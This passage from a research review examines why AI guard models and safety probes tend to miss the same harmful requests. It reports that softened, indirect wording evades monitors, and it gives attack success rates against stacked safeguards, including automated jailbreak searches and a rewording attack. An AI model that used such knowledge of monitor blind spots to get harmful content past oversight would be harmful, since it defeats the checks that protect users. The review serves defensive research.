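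The test used indirect requests that Gemma had answered, of which Qwen3Guard normally flagged 26%. It flagged 91% when the researcher added half of the average change, and 100% with the full change. With random changes of the same size, it flagged between 26% and 28%.

Blunt versions of harmful requests might also make the harm clearer, so this result alone doesn't show that Qwen3Guard responds to bluntness itself. Karne therefore repeated the test with a change measured on 450 harmless prompts, each written at the same three levels. Adding that change made Qwen3Guard flag 96% of the indirect harmful requests. Karne also tested the original change after removing the part that matched the model's internal signal for harm, and the rest still raised the figure to 85%.

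This is good evidence that Qwen3Guard treats blunt wording as a sign of harm, separately from the request's purpose. This shortcut is similar to the keywords and refusal wording that other researchers found, and retraining on requests at all three levels weakened it. But the experiment covered only one guard model. Karne also warns that information about harm may be spread across the model, so that removing a single signal would not eliminate it.

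Gemma, the target model, seems to have a similar weakness. At all three levels, its internal signal for harm was much weaker for the requests it answered than for those it refused. The signal dropped sharply when the wording of a request became soft enough for Gemma to answer. Latent Guard relies on this signal, so it tends to miss the requests that Gemma fails to refuse.

### How often pairs of monitors miss together

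Karne's results for pairs of the seven monitors show that many of their misses coincide. The monitors could all be weak on indirect requests without this overlap, if they missed different ones.

With each monitor at its own threshold, WildGuard missed 177 of the 344 requests, Qwen3Guard missed 245, and both missed 166. If their misses were independent, both would have missed only about 126. The correlation between their misses (φ) is about 0.51, and the highest value possible with these two miss rates is 0.65. All 344 requests had already got past Gemma, so the difference between blunt and indirect wording can't account for most of this correlation.

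Qwen3Guard would be of little use to someone who already runs WildGuard, since it caught only 11 of the 177 requests WildGuard missed. The same calculation for the other monitors follows.

| Second monitor | Recall on all 344 requests | Recall on the 177 that WildGuard missed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 56% | 39% |
| Latent Guard | 24% | 14% |
| Linear probe | 22% | 9% |
| Attention probe | 25% | 8% |
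| Qwen3Guard | 29% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7% | 1% |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that WildGuard had missed than on the full set. Pairing WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard worked best. Together the two missed 108 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone, but they flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%. At a false-positive rate of 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so most of the improvement came from allowing more false alarms.

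Karne also compared all 21 pairs under the equal-budget rule, with stricter thresholds so that the two models in a pair together flagged no more than 1% of ordinary prompts. Fifteen pairs shared more misses than expected if their errors were independent, two shared the expected number, and four shared slightly fewer. Even the largest excess was moderate, with WildGuard and Qwen3Guard both missing the same 203 requests, 23 more than expected.

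When two monitors were combined so that either could flag a request, no pair did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, which missed 153 requests. The best pair missed 163, and all seven monitors together missed 184.

Shared misses are only part of the reason, because the stricter thresholds also lowered the best monitor's recall. Even if their misses had been independent, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together would have missed 149 requests, hardly fewer than 153. Averaging the two monitors' scores reduced the misses to 133, but averaging beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs.

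Small differences from gpt-oss-safeguard's result may not be reliable. Its scores for harmful requests are so close to 1 that numerical noise can change the verdict, and 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs. Karne used the majority verdict from three runs. The main comparison gives 153 misses, but the tables for other thresholds give 162 for the same setting, almost as many as the best pair missed.

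### Pairs that learned from WildGuardMix

These results also allow a rough check of whether monitors trained on the same data tend to miss the same requests. WildGuard, the two probes and Latent Guard were all trained on WildGuardMix. For the six pairs among these four monitors, the number of requests that both monitors missed was on average 15.8 higher than independent errors would predict. For the other fifteen pairs, the average excess was 5.9.

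That difference is consistent with shared data causing shared misses, but WildGuard's results with other monitors weaken the comparison. Its pairs with Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard had an average excess of 15.3, almost the same as for the pairs that shared WildGuardMix. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard had the largest excess of any pair. Qwen3Guard's training data is undisclosed and could include WildGuardMix, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

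The monitors also differ in ways other than training data. The two probes and Latent Guard all read Gemma's internal activity, so their misses would probably coincide somewhat even if they had learned from different prompts. Llama Guard 3 misses so many of the requests that any pair including it can have only slightly more joint misses than independence predicts. gpt-oss-safeguard was the most independent monitor. Its joint misses with every monitor except WildGuard almost exactly matched what independence predicts, but it differs from the other guard models in size and method as well as training data.

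### Harm categories and differences between models

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison of 19 guard models and moderation services, and it gives some idea of which subjects many guard models handle badly. Its test set has more than 100,000 examples based on over 150 real policies, such as Instagram's rules and professional codes for lawyers. Language models wrote the examples, which come in safe and unsafe versions. The test set is also called GuardSet-X, and it appears under that name in GSPR's training data.

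On the examples based on Instagram's rules, the 19 models' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, such as impersonation. None of the models caught more than 56.1% of the requests involving unsafe computer code.

These averages show which categories are difficult, but not whether the models miss the same examples. The original harm policies of many guard models also don't cover everything Instagram forbids, so some low scores may reflect a difference in policy.

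Some weaknesses also shrink in newer versions. F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 for the first Llama Guard to 0.692 for Llama Guard 4. Kang and colleagues found less consistent improvement on common harms. For example, Llama Guard 4 scored slightly lower than Llama Guard 3 on hate speech.

Guard models can catch very different shares of the unsafe examples in the same test data. In the legal domain, a 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian caught 74.3%, WildGuard 63.8%, the stricter version of Aegis-Guard 36.2%, and ShieldGemma 9B 1.5%. Granite Guardian must therefore have caught most of the examples that ShieldGemma missed.

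High recall can be misleading here too. Llama Guard 4 caught 65.8% of the unsafe legal examples, but its F1 of 56.6 implies a precision of about 50%. Since about half of the examples are unsafe, random flagging would have been about as precise. Llama Guard 3 1B had a precision close to 50% in every domain. Such a model's misses may correlate little with those of other models, but adding it to a system would mostly produce false alarms.

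Kang and colleagues also tested five of the better models against attacks. They took unsafe examples that all five had correctly flagged and added text designed to change the verdict. Averaged across domains, the attacks succeeded in 92.8% of cases against Granite Guardian 5B, 64.5% to 77.6% against MD-Judge 2, Aegis-Guard and a classifier based on GPT-4o, and 19.8% against WildGuard.

If all five models received the same altered texts, at most 19.8% of those texts could have got past every model, and WildGuard would have caught at least 79% of those that got past Granite Guardian. On Karne's softened requests, by comparison, WildGuard caught about 45% of those that got past Llama Guard 3, and Llama Guard 3 caught only two of the 177 that got past WildGuard.

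## Whether shared training data are the cause

Several guard models miss many of the same indirectly worded requests, and many guard models were trained on the same public datasets. These findings don't show that the datasets caused this overlap. The causal claim is that two guard models' misses would coincide less often if the models had less training data in common and nothing else about them changed.

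No published study seems to have tested whether guard models that share more training data are more likely to make the same errors. The closest evidence comes from small classifiers trained on loan and census records, from learning theory, and from general-purpose language models answering exam questions. It suggests that shared training data can make models fail on the same inputs, but that other things guard models have in common can too.

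### Possible causes and what each predicts

| Possible cause of shared misses | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Overlapping training data | φ rises with the overlap, even if the base model, labels and policy stay the same |
| Item difficulty | Models with no data in common still miss the same requests, and φ is close to 0 among equally hard requests |
| A common base model | φ stays high when the safety data differ and falls when one developer changes the base model |
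| A common labelling or generating model | Misses follow that model's own mistakes, even if the training prompts differ |
| A common definition of harm | Most shared misses concern requests that both models' policies allow |
| Distance from the training data | φ is higher for unfamiliar kinds of request, regardless of the overlap |

Several of these causes can apply to the same pair. Aegis-Guard and Llama Guard, for example, share both a base model and Meta's labelled examples. If they miss the same requests, either could be the reason.

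Buying guard models from different companies doesn't remove all of these links. Ghanem argues that different suppliers usually use different alignment procedures and sometimes different model lineages, but that their training data typically still overlap.

*HaloGuard 2.0* provides some evidence on how much the definition of harm matters. It reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of its output guard made on its own development data and six benchmarks. It judged 66.6% to be genuine mistakes by the guard, and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some errors counted under two causes. These figures include false alarms as well as misses, and they describe only one model.

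Errors of this kind could produce a substantial correlation by themselves. Suppose a benchmark labels 1,000 prompts as harmful, but 60 of them are harmless under the policy that two guard models follow. Both models correctly pass those 60, and each independently misses 140 of the remaining 940. Each model then appears to miss 200 prompts, and they appear to share about 81 misses, compared with the 40 expected by chance. The correlation (φ) between their apparent misses would be about 0.26, even though their genuine misses are unrelated.

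The effect of sharing training data is particularly hard to separate from the effect of requests being unlike that data. If the public pool contains no requests in financial jargon, such requests will be unlike the training data of every model that uses the pool, and both explanations predict shared misses. To tell them apart, researchers would need a model trained on data that do include such requests. If that model catches them, the gap in the pool probably caused the shared misses. If it misses them too, the requests may simply be hard to classify.

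### An experiment that varied the overlap

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tests the effect of shared training data most directly, though not on guard models. It examines whether companies that build algorithms from the same data tend to fail the same people.

They used three datasets, each of which supports more than one prediction about the same person:

- 1,000 German credit contracts, with models predicting whether the loan was good or bad and whether the amount exceeded 2,000
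- US census records for 3.6 million people, with models predicting employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance
- records of 21,790 law students, with models predicting whether they passed the bar exam and whether their grades were above average

In the "fixed" condition, the team trained the models for all tasks on data from the same *n* people. In the "disjoint" condition, it trained each model on data from a different set of *n* people in the same dataset. The team tried logistic regression, support vector machines, gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks. For each training-set size, it ran 25 trials, with five training runs on each of five random samples.

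The researchers measured joint failure with the ratio

*H* = P(all models fail) / (P(model 1 fails) × … × P(model *k* fails)),

which is 1 if failures are independent. For two guard models that each miss 20% of harmful prompts and jointly miss 12%, *H* is 3.

The fixed condition generally had the higher ratio across the datasets and types of model, while the models' individual error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference. The paper plots its ratios as curves and gives no overall figure for the size of the effect. In some of the census results, the disjoint condition was as bad or worse. Bommasani and colleagues note that cases in which every model fails are sensitive to chance.

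This is good evidence that sharing training examples can make models fail together, because the researchers controlled the overlap. It is less clear how well the result applies to guard models, which read text and are far larger.

The models in this experiment also had different tasks, so even in the fixed condition they trained on data about the same people but with different labels. This resembles the case of Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, whose developers both used Anthropic's prompts but labelled them separately. Two guard models that also share labels might have more errors in common, but the experiment doesn't test this.

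The disjoint condition is more like two developers picking different prompts from HH-RLHF than two developers using unrelated sources. Both samples would still have HH-RLHF's gaps. The difference between the two conditions was often largest when the training sets were small, probably because two large samples from one source resemble each other even when they share no examples. For guard models with tens of thousands of training examples, the choice of source may therefore matter more than how many examples the models share.

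### Different models trained on the same data

Li and colleagues conclude in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* that shared datasets contribute to correlated errors. But they never trained models for the same task on different data, so their experiments can't isolate this effect. The experiments do show how much the correlation can vary when the data stay the same.

The team trained several kinds of model on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of common objects, and tested them on 500 others. Errors were highly correlated between two convolutional networks, which are designed for images, between two simpler neural networks, and between two methods based on decision trees. But the convolutional networks' errors correlated only weakly with those of the other models. If shared data were enough to make models fail together, the errors of all these pairs should have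 been strongly correlated.

In a test closer to the case of guard models, Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on 900 labelled sentences from financial news. Correlations were more widespread than in the image test. They attribute this to the models' similar architecture, but the shared fine-tuning sentences, overlapping pretraining text or a few ambiguous sentences could also explain it.

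The study also gives some evidence that a strong cue can make different models err alike. The researchers trained eight models to predict Californian house prices, each without one of the eight features. The four models with the most similar errors each lacked a feature of little predictive value, such as the number of households, so they all still had location and income, the best predictors of price. Two guard models might likewise make the same errors if one cue dominates both training sets, even if many of the examples differ.

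*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) reports the opposite case, in which the classifiers' errors were almost uncorrelated. The classifiers used separate training examples and separate features, and the covariance of their errors was around 0.01. Two classifiers that are each right 60% of the time and make identical errors would have a covariance of 0.24, so at that accuracy a covariance of 0.01 is equivalent to a φ of about 0.04. Because the classifiers differed in both training examples and features, the result doesn't show which mattered. Developers also can't easily copy the approach, since two guard models have to read the same words.

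### When retraining on the same data can't help

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask when a developer with only one dataset can produce several models that don't all fail on the same input. For an input *x* with correct label *f*\*(*x*), they define the conjunctive error of *k* models as

*e*ₖ(*x*) = 1 if *h*ᵢ(*x*) ≠ *f*\*(*x*) for every model *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ, and 0 otherwise.

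The quantity of interest is the probability that every guard model misses a given harmful prompt. This probability is taken over possible training samples and the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples.

Let *q* be the probability that one newly trained model gets the prompt *x* wrong. If *k* models are trained on independent samples, the probability that they all get it wrong is *q*ᵏ. For example, if *q* is 20%, two models both get the prompt wrong 4% of the time. If the models share a sample, the probability depends on why a single model fails.

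A model may fail because its training sample lacks the relevant examples. Suppose requests in financial jargon make up 0.1% of a large collection, and a model misses them unless it has seen at least one. The probability that a random sample of 1,000 prompts contains none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Every model trained on such a sample will miss these requests, and retraining on it will not help. If two models are trained on separate random samples of 1,000, the chance that both samples lack these requests is about 14%.

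A larger sample would also help. In this example, a single sample needs about 4,600 prompts to bring the 37% below 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the sample size must grow by a factor at least proportional to ln(1/γ) to reduce the probability of joint failure on an input to γ.

The proof uses an artificial problem in which one input, chosen at random, has the label 1 and all the others have the label 0. If that input is missing from the sample, the sample contains only zeros and gives no information about which input has the label 1. An accurate model can assign 1 to only a few inputs, so even with several models, probably none will assign it to the right one.

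Guard models are usually in a better position, because they can generalise from one harm to another, as Fomin's probes did with AdvBench. But the theory also assumes that new samples can contain what the first one lacked. If the entire public pool has no requests in financial jargon, a larger or separate sample from it will have none either.

A model may instead fail because of random choices during training. For example, McCoy and colleagues trained copies of BERT on the same data, and their accuracy on one kind of sentence pair varied widely, so some copies got pairs right that others got wrong. Retraining on the same data can help with errors like these.

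Cohen and colleagues give a guarantee for this case. It applies to training methods whose verdict on any given input rarely changes with the sample, as long as the random choices stay the same. If ρ is the probability that two samples lead to different verdicts and *q* is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of training samples,

P(all *k* models are wrong) ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ.

If *q* is 5% and ρ is 1%, then for at least 90% of training samples, three models trained on the same sample would all miss the prompt at most 0.8% of the time. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for guard models. The researchers also point out that a developer with enough data would usually do better to train each model on a separate part of it.

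If the failure probability *q* varies between prompts, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model, classifiers trained on separate samples will still have correlated failures across a whole test set. Differences in prompt difficulty should therefore produce some correlation in any experiment on data overlap, even when the overlap is zero.

### Shared base models and shared teachers

The same theory explains how a common base model could cause joint failures. Suppose half of the available base models produce a guard model that misses a certain request 5% of the time, and the other half produce one that misses it 35% of the time. Two guard models with independently chosen base models both miss it 4% of the time. If they share a base model, both miss it 6.25% of the time, even if their fine-tuning data are separate. Cohen and colleagues add that repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't fix a blind spot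 that comes from the base model.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues also trained image classifiers to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They built some on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, and trained others with the same architecture from scratch. Surprisingly to the researchers, the classifiers trained from scratch failed together most often relative to chance. They suggest that CLIP's broad training kept its classifiers from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs. By the same reasoning, a good base model could make a guard model less dependent on the quirks of the public datasets.

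How developers adapt the base model also seems to affect how much classifiers fail together. In both the image and the text experiments, classifiers made by training only a small final layer on an unchanged pretrained model failed together more than fully fine-tuned ones. This could be relevant to safety probes that read the activity of the same target model. The text result is less informative, though, because the classifiers handled unrelated material such as film reviews and news, and the team could compare only failure rates for groups of texts.

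Li and colleagues found that some base models led to lower error rates on several datasets. This correlation between average scores doesn't show whether two guard models built on the same base would miss the same requests.

Classifiers may also share blind spots because the same model labelled their training data. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) had one network label 240,000 images of handwritten digits, then used those labels to train 20 varied networks further. They counted how many different alterations of an image an attacker would need to fool 85% of the networks, where a network is fooled if at least one alteration works on it. After the training, the number fell substantially, although each network was about as easy to fool as before, which suggests that the networks had come to share more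 of their weaknesses.

The experiment with 20 networks suggests that guard models trained on GPT-4's labels may share blind spots. But the networks shared images as well as labels, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also used deliberately altered images, which differ from ordinary harmful requests.

The researchers also compared groups of digit classifiers. A group whose members differed in both architecture and training was considerably harder to fool than a group that shared one architecture, even when the members of the single-architecture group had trained on different parts of the data.

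### Correlated errors in general language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for features that predict which language models make similar mistakes. They used multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

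On average, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where random choice would give about 13%. On HELM they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The table shows how much higher the rate was for certain pairs. The last row combines three of the paper's regression coefficients.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face, 349 models | HELM, 71 models |
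|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not included |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models that shared neither. In a third test, 20 models rated how well applicants fitted a job. Accuracy again predicted correlated errors, but the effect of a shared company was not statistically significant.

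The analysis has no variable for training data, so it can't show how much of any effect comes from data. For example, a company may reuse data across its models, in which case the effect of shared data would appear as an effect of the company. Models from different companies may also have undisclosed links. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

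Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Their measure adjusts for the agreement expected by chance given two models' accuracy.

Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain that trend, because the models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Shared post-training data could explain that difference, but the researchers don't settle on a cause.

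*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) also looks beyond difficulty, by comparing the wrong answers that models chose. All 37 of the language models it covers failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If they had been guessing, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, so on many questions the models agreed on a wrong answer more than guessing would predict. The cause could be shared training data, a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key.

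Researchers can't repeat this test with guard models, because "safe" is the only wrong answer for a harmful prompt. Two models that miss the same prompt always give the same wrong label, whether they learned the same bad rule or were both unsure. Harm scores would help distinguish these cases. If both models score a harmful prompt at 0.01, a shared rule is more plausible than if both score it just under the threshold.

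*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It lists shared web data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes. These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. If yes and no outcomes were equally common, two sets of unrelated forecasts, scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have an error correlation of about 0.86.

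The result on accuracy is the most important of these for guard models. If it holds for them too, the best guard models may tend to miss the same requests even if their developers use different data. A fair test of the effect of shared data would need to compare pairs of models with similar accuracy. Otherwise, an effect of accuracy could look like an effect of shared data.

### The missing experiment

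Researchers could isolate the effect of shared data by training several pairs of guard models and varying only how much training data the two models in each pair share. Every model would start from the same base model and learn from 20,000 examples, all labeled by the same annotators under a single policy. The two models in a pair would share 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their examples. At 50%, they would have 10,000 examples in common and 10,000 each of their own. Every training set would need the same balance of harm categories, disguises and prompt lengths.

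The experiment should test both taking the examples that the models don't share from the same source and taking them from different sources. If joint misses fell only when the sources differed, developers could still use a few of the same prompts as long as their main sources were different. Newly written prompts would be best, because a base model may have seen public ones during pretraining.

The researchers would set every model's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, then record each model's verdict on every harmful test prompt. They would also have to remove the effect of item difficulty. One way is to train 20 reference models on separate data from outside the public pool, which gives 190 pairs with no examples in common. If *p* is the miss rate of each model, *p*₁₂ the joint miss rate of the pair under test and *p*₀ the average joint miss rate of the reference pairs, the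 adjusted correlation is

φ_adj = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₀) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose that each model misses 20% of harmful prompts, the pair under test jointly misses 10%, and the reference pairs jointly miss 6.25%. The ordinary φ is about 0.38, and the adjusted value is about 0.23. The reference models would need the same base model, policy and miss rate as the pair under test, so that the adjustment also removes the effects of those factors. They must not be trained on the public pool, because if they had the same gaps as the models under test, the calculation would count those gaps as difficulty and subtract the effect that the experiment is meant to measure.

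If shared data cause shared misses, the adjusted correlation should rise with the overlap in training data. If it stays flat, difficulty, the base model or the policy is a better explanation. Two models trained on exactly the same data would still differ, because their training would involve different random choices.

The researchers could also deliberately leave requests in financial jargon out of both training sets, one, or neither. If both models miss these requests only when both sets lack them, the missing data are the cause. This would test for a particular blind spot, which a correlation across thousands of varied prompts might not reveal.

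Ten pairs at each of the five levels would take 100 training runs for each choice of sources. This is probably feasible, since the original Llama Guard needed only 500 training steps. The test set may take more work. Halving the width of the confidence interval that Klein and colleagues found with 400 inputs would take about 1,600 harmful prompts, and people would have to check every label against the policy.

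WildGuard is an easier place to start because its training dataset, WildGuardMix, is public. Researchers could retrain it ten times with different random seeds and list the requests that every copy misses. They could then train a different base model on the same data, and the original base model on different data. Requests that are still missed with the new base model but caught with the new data would be good candidates for blind spots that come from WildGuardMix.

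## What correlated errors do to a layered defence

Guard models that miss the same requests protect an application less than their separate miss rates suggest, whatever the reason for the overlap. How much that matters depends largely on the other safeguards. Limiting what the application can do can reduce the harm from a missed request, whereas another guard model may miss the same request.

### The case for adding layers

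Supporters of layered defence often explain it with the Swiss cheese model from accident research. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections substantially even though each sometimes fails.

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) applies the idea to language models by recommending several stacked guardrails that filter prompts and replies, alongside safety training in the target model. The reason given is that "the mistakes of different guardrails and defense techniques are likely to be uncorrelated", but the paper offers no measurements to support this.

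Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the combined failure rate stays at 10%, which is worse than one safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

Some papers calculate miss rates as if errors were independent. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), for example, multiplies the miss rates of several intrusion detectors to get the miss rate of the whole system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula but notes that it needs correcting when errors are not independent.

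Layering can still be worthwhile when the safeguards' errors are correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second safeguard helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through, and that correlation shrinks this gain without removing it. In the earlier example of two guard models with a φ of 0.5, the second still catches 80 of the first one's 200 misses. A second safeguard also adds false alarms, which is partly why no pair of monitors in Karne's test beat the best single monitor when both had the same false-alarm limit.

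### Why more layers may not help

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, calculates what a common cause of failure does to a stack. Suppose that with probability γ something happens that can make every layer fail at once, and that otherwise the layers miss harmful inputs independently, at rates ε₁ to ε*ₖ*. Then

P(all layers miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × … × ε*ₖ*.

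Under this formula, a developer can't guarantee a joint miss rate below γ by adding more layers. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical case in which all guard models miss the same 2% of harmful requests and each independently misses 20% of the rest.

| Number of guard models | Joint miss rate without the shared blind spot | Joint miss rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.9% |
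| 3 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% |

The blind spot hardly affects one guard model's score, but it accounts for nearly all the inputs that five models together miss. Eslamimehr lists shared training data, base models and policy taxonomies among the reasons why layers fail together, but doesn't estimate γ for real guard models. The formula therefore shows why even a small shared blind spot could matter, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

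To find common causes of failure, Dung and Mai assessed seven methods for making AI models safe under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. They judged that three of the cheapest methods would fail under the same five conditions. These were RLHF, RLAIF (a version of RLHF that uses feedback from an AI model) and weak-to-strong generalisation (in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model).

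Their ratings are tentative judgements, not test results, and cover training methods rather than guard models. But one of their conclusions also applies to guard models. A safeguard that fails fairly often can add more protection to a layered defence than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions from the other layers.

### Attacking seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a real stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, then repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B, which refuses harmful requests much more readily. Both are old, small models. For each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, an automated search looked for a wording that would get past the safeguard and draw a harmful reply. The search adapted to each safeguard, and the researchers ran it three times.

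The table shows the results for Vicuna with each safeguard on its own. The last column is the share of 100 harmless prompts that got no answer because either the safeguard blocked them or Vicuna refused.

| Safeguard | How it works | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text to which the target model gives a low probability | 72% | 8% |
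| Token-anomaly check | Blocks text with unusual surface statistics | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies the target model's activity early in its network | 75% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies activity halfway through the network | 73% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation voting | Runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | 65% | 20% |
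| Guard model | Checks the prompt and the reply | 3% | 26% |

The study separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Do the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when the attacker works on each one separately?
- Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt?
- What gets through the whole stack when the attacker works on all of it at once?

An attacker might find one wording that gets a request past a likelihood filter and another that gets it past a guard model, but no single wording that gets past both.

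### Requests that get past separate safeguards

For the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, the φ for successful attacks ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. These values aren't strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because repeated runs with no safeguard also produced correlated successes. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search three times against Vicuna without a safeguard, and the average φ between two runs was 0.620. Only five pairs exceeded this control, by at most 0.026. The typical 95% confidence interval for a pair was 0.343 wide, so no pair was distinguishable from the control.

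The safeguards' failures were far from independent, but much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier than others to get Vicuna to answer, whichever safeguard was present. When the researchers adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. In a second analysis, which estimated each request's difficulty from all the results together, difficulty accounted for 83% of the overlap.

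Those percentages may not apply to other models. On Llama 2, the same adjustment removed only 34% of the overlap. The search succeeded on only about 15% of requests against the unprotected Llama 2, and the control's φ varied from 0.171 to 0.504 between pairs of runs, too widely for a useful comparison.

The guard model's φ with the other safeguards was much lower, between 0.014 and 0.110, because it blocked nearly everything and so had too few failures to correlate with theirs. This kind of analysis therefore reveals less about strong safeguards, which developers would most want to use, than about weak ones.

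### Failures on the same prompt

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 prompts from the searches through every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of 1, the highest possible value, because neither blocked any prompts and the outcome in both cases was Vicuna's own reply. A developer who looked only at φ might conclude that the two shared a serious blind spot, rather than that neither worked against this attack.

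A high block rate can mislead too. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but almost as many attacks succeeded as with no safeguard, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. Karne's guard models had a similar weakness, since they caught fewer of the requests that the target model would answer. Both results suggest that any test of a layered defence should include the unprotected model.

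### What gets through the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the six safeguards other than the guard model as a single stack. In the separate tests, 47% of requests had got past all six, which suggested the stack would let through the same share, but it let through 57%. The best of the six had let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five reduced that by only about seven percentage points. On Llama 2, the stack let through 6.3% instead of the predicted 1.3%, no better than its best safeguard alone.

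None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member, although the separate tests had predicted an improvement. Chance in the attack search may explain much of this. Each run against the unprotected Vicuna succeeded on about 74% of requests, but with a φ of 0.620 between runs, two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. Treating those runs as tests of two different safeguards would therefore predict a seven-point drop in attack success, even though no safeguard was present. The predicted success rates for the four pairs were between 59% and 67%, and most of the safeguards in them had little effect.

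The guard model was the only layer that made a large difference, and how much it helped depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested an attack in which a language model reworded each request. The original search tried 720 candidate prompts per request and got past the guard model on 3% of attempts. The rewording attack typically tried 24 and got past it on 19%. The reworded requests seemed harmless, much like the indirect requests that Karne's guard models missed.

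The rewording attack succeeded on 22% of attempts against the unprotected Vicuna. The guard model therefore lowered that attack's success rate by about three points, compared with 71 points for the original search. This comparison is rough because the attacker searched separately for prompts in each case, but it shows that a guard model can look very effective against one attack and nearly useless against another.

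The study can't show how two guard models would perform together, because the stack contains only one. It also provides little evidence about shared training data. The two probes were trained on the same prompts, but the other learned safeguards have no training data in common. The probes had the highest φ of any pair, 0.646, but that is barely above the control. The early-layer probe also distinguished two collections of harmless prompts better than it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the two probes may have little in common as detectors of harm.

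### False refusals

When defences wrongly refuse the same harmless prompts, a larger stack should refuse fewer harmless prompts overall than it would if the refusals were independent, as happens with two guard models. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test of seven defences, 60% of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one. The figure would have been 81% if the refusals had been independent, and 39%, the rate for the refusal prompt alone, if they had overlapped completely.

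That benefit disappeared in the assembled stack, which refused 83%, including 23 of the 100 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. The researchers attribute the extra refusals to interactions between layers. The refusal prompt changes Vicuna's instructions and perturbation voting changes the text of the request, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

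Two input guards shouldn't affect each other's results, because both check the same prompt without changing it. The application refuses exactly the prompts that at least one of them flags. If their false alarms overlap, it should therefore refuse fewer harmless prompts than if the false alarms were on different prompts. An output guard is less predictable, because another safeguard may have changed the reply it checks.

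The harmless prompts in both test sets resemble harmful ones, so these rates are probably much higher than ordinary users would experience. Still, a threshold chosen on one kind of text may not suit another. The researchers set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but the probe blocked 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts.

### How many layers two classifiers are worth

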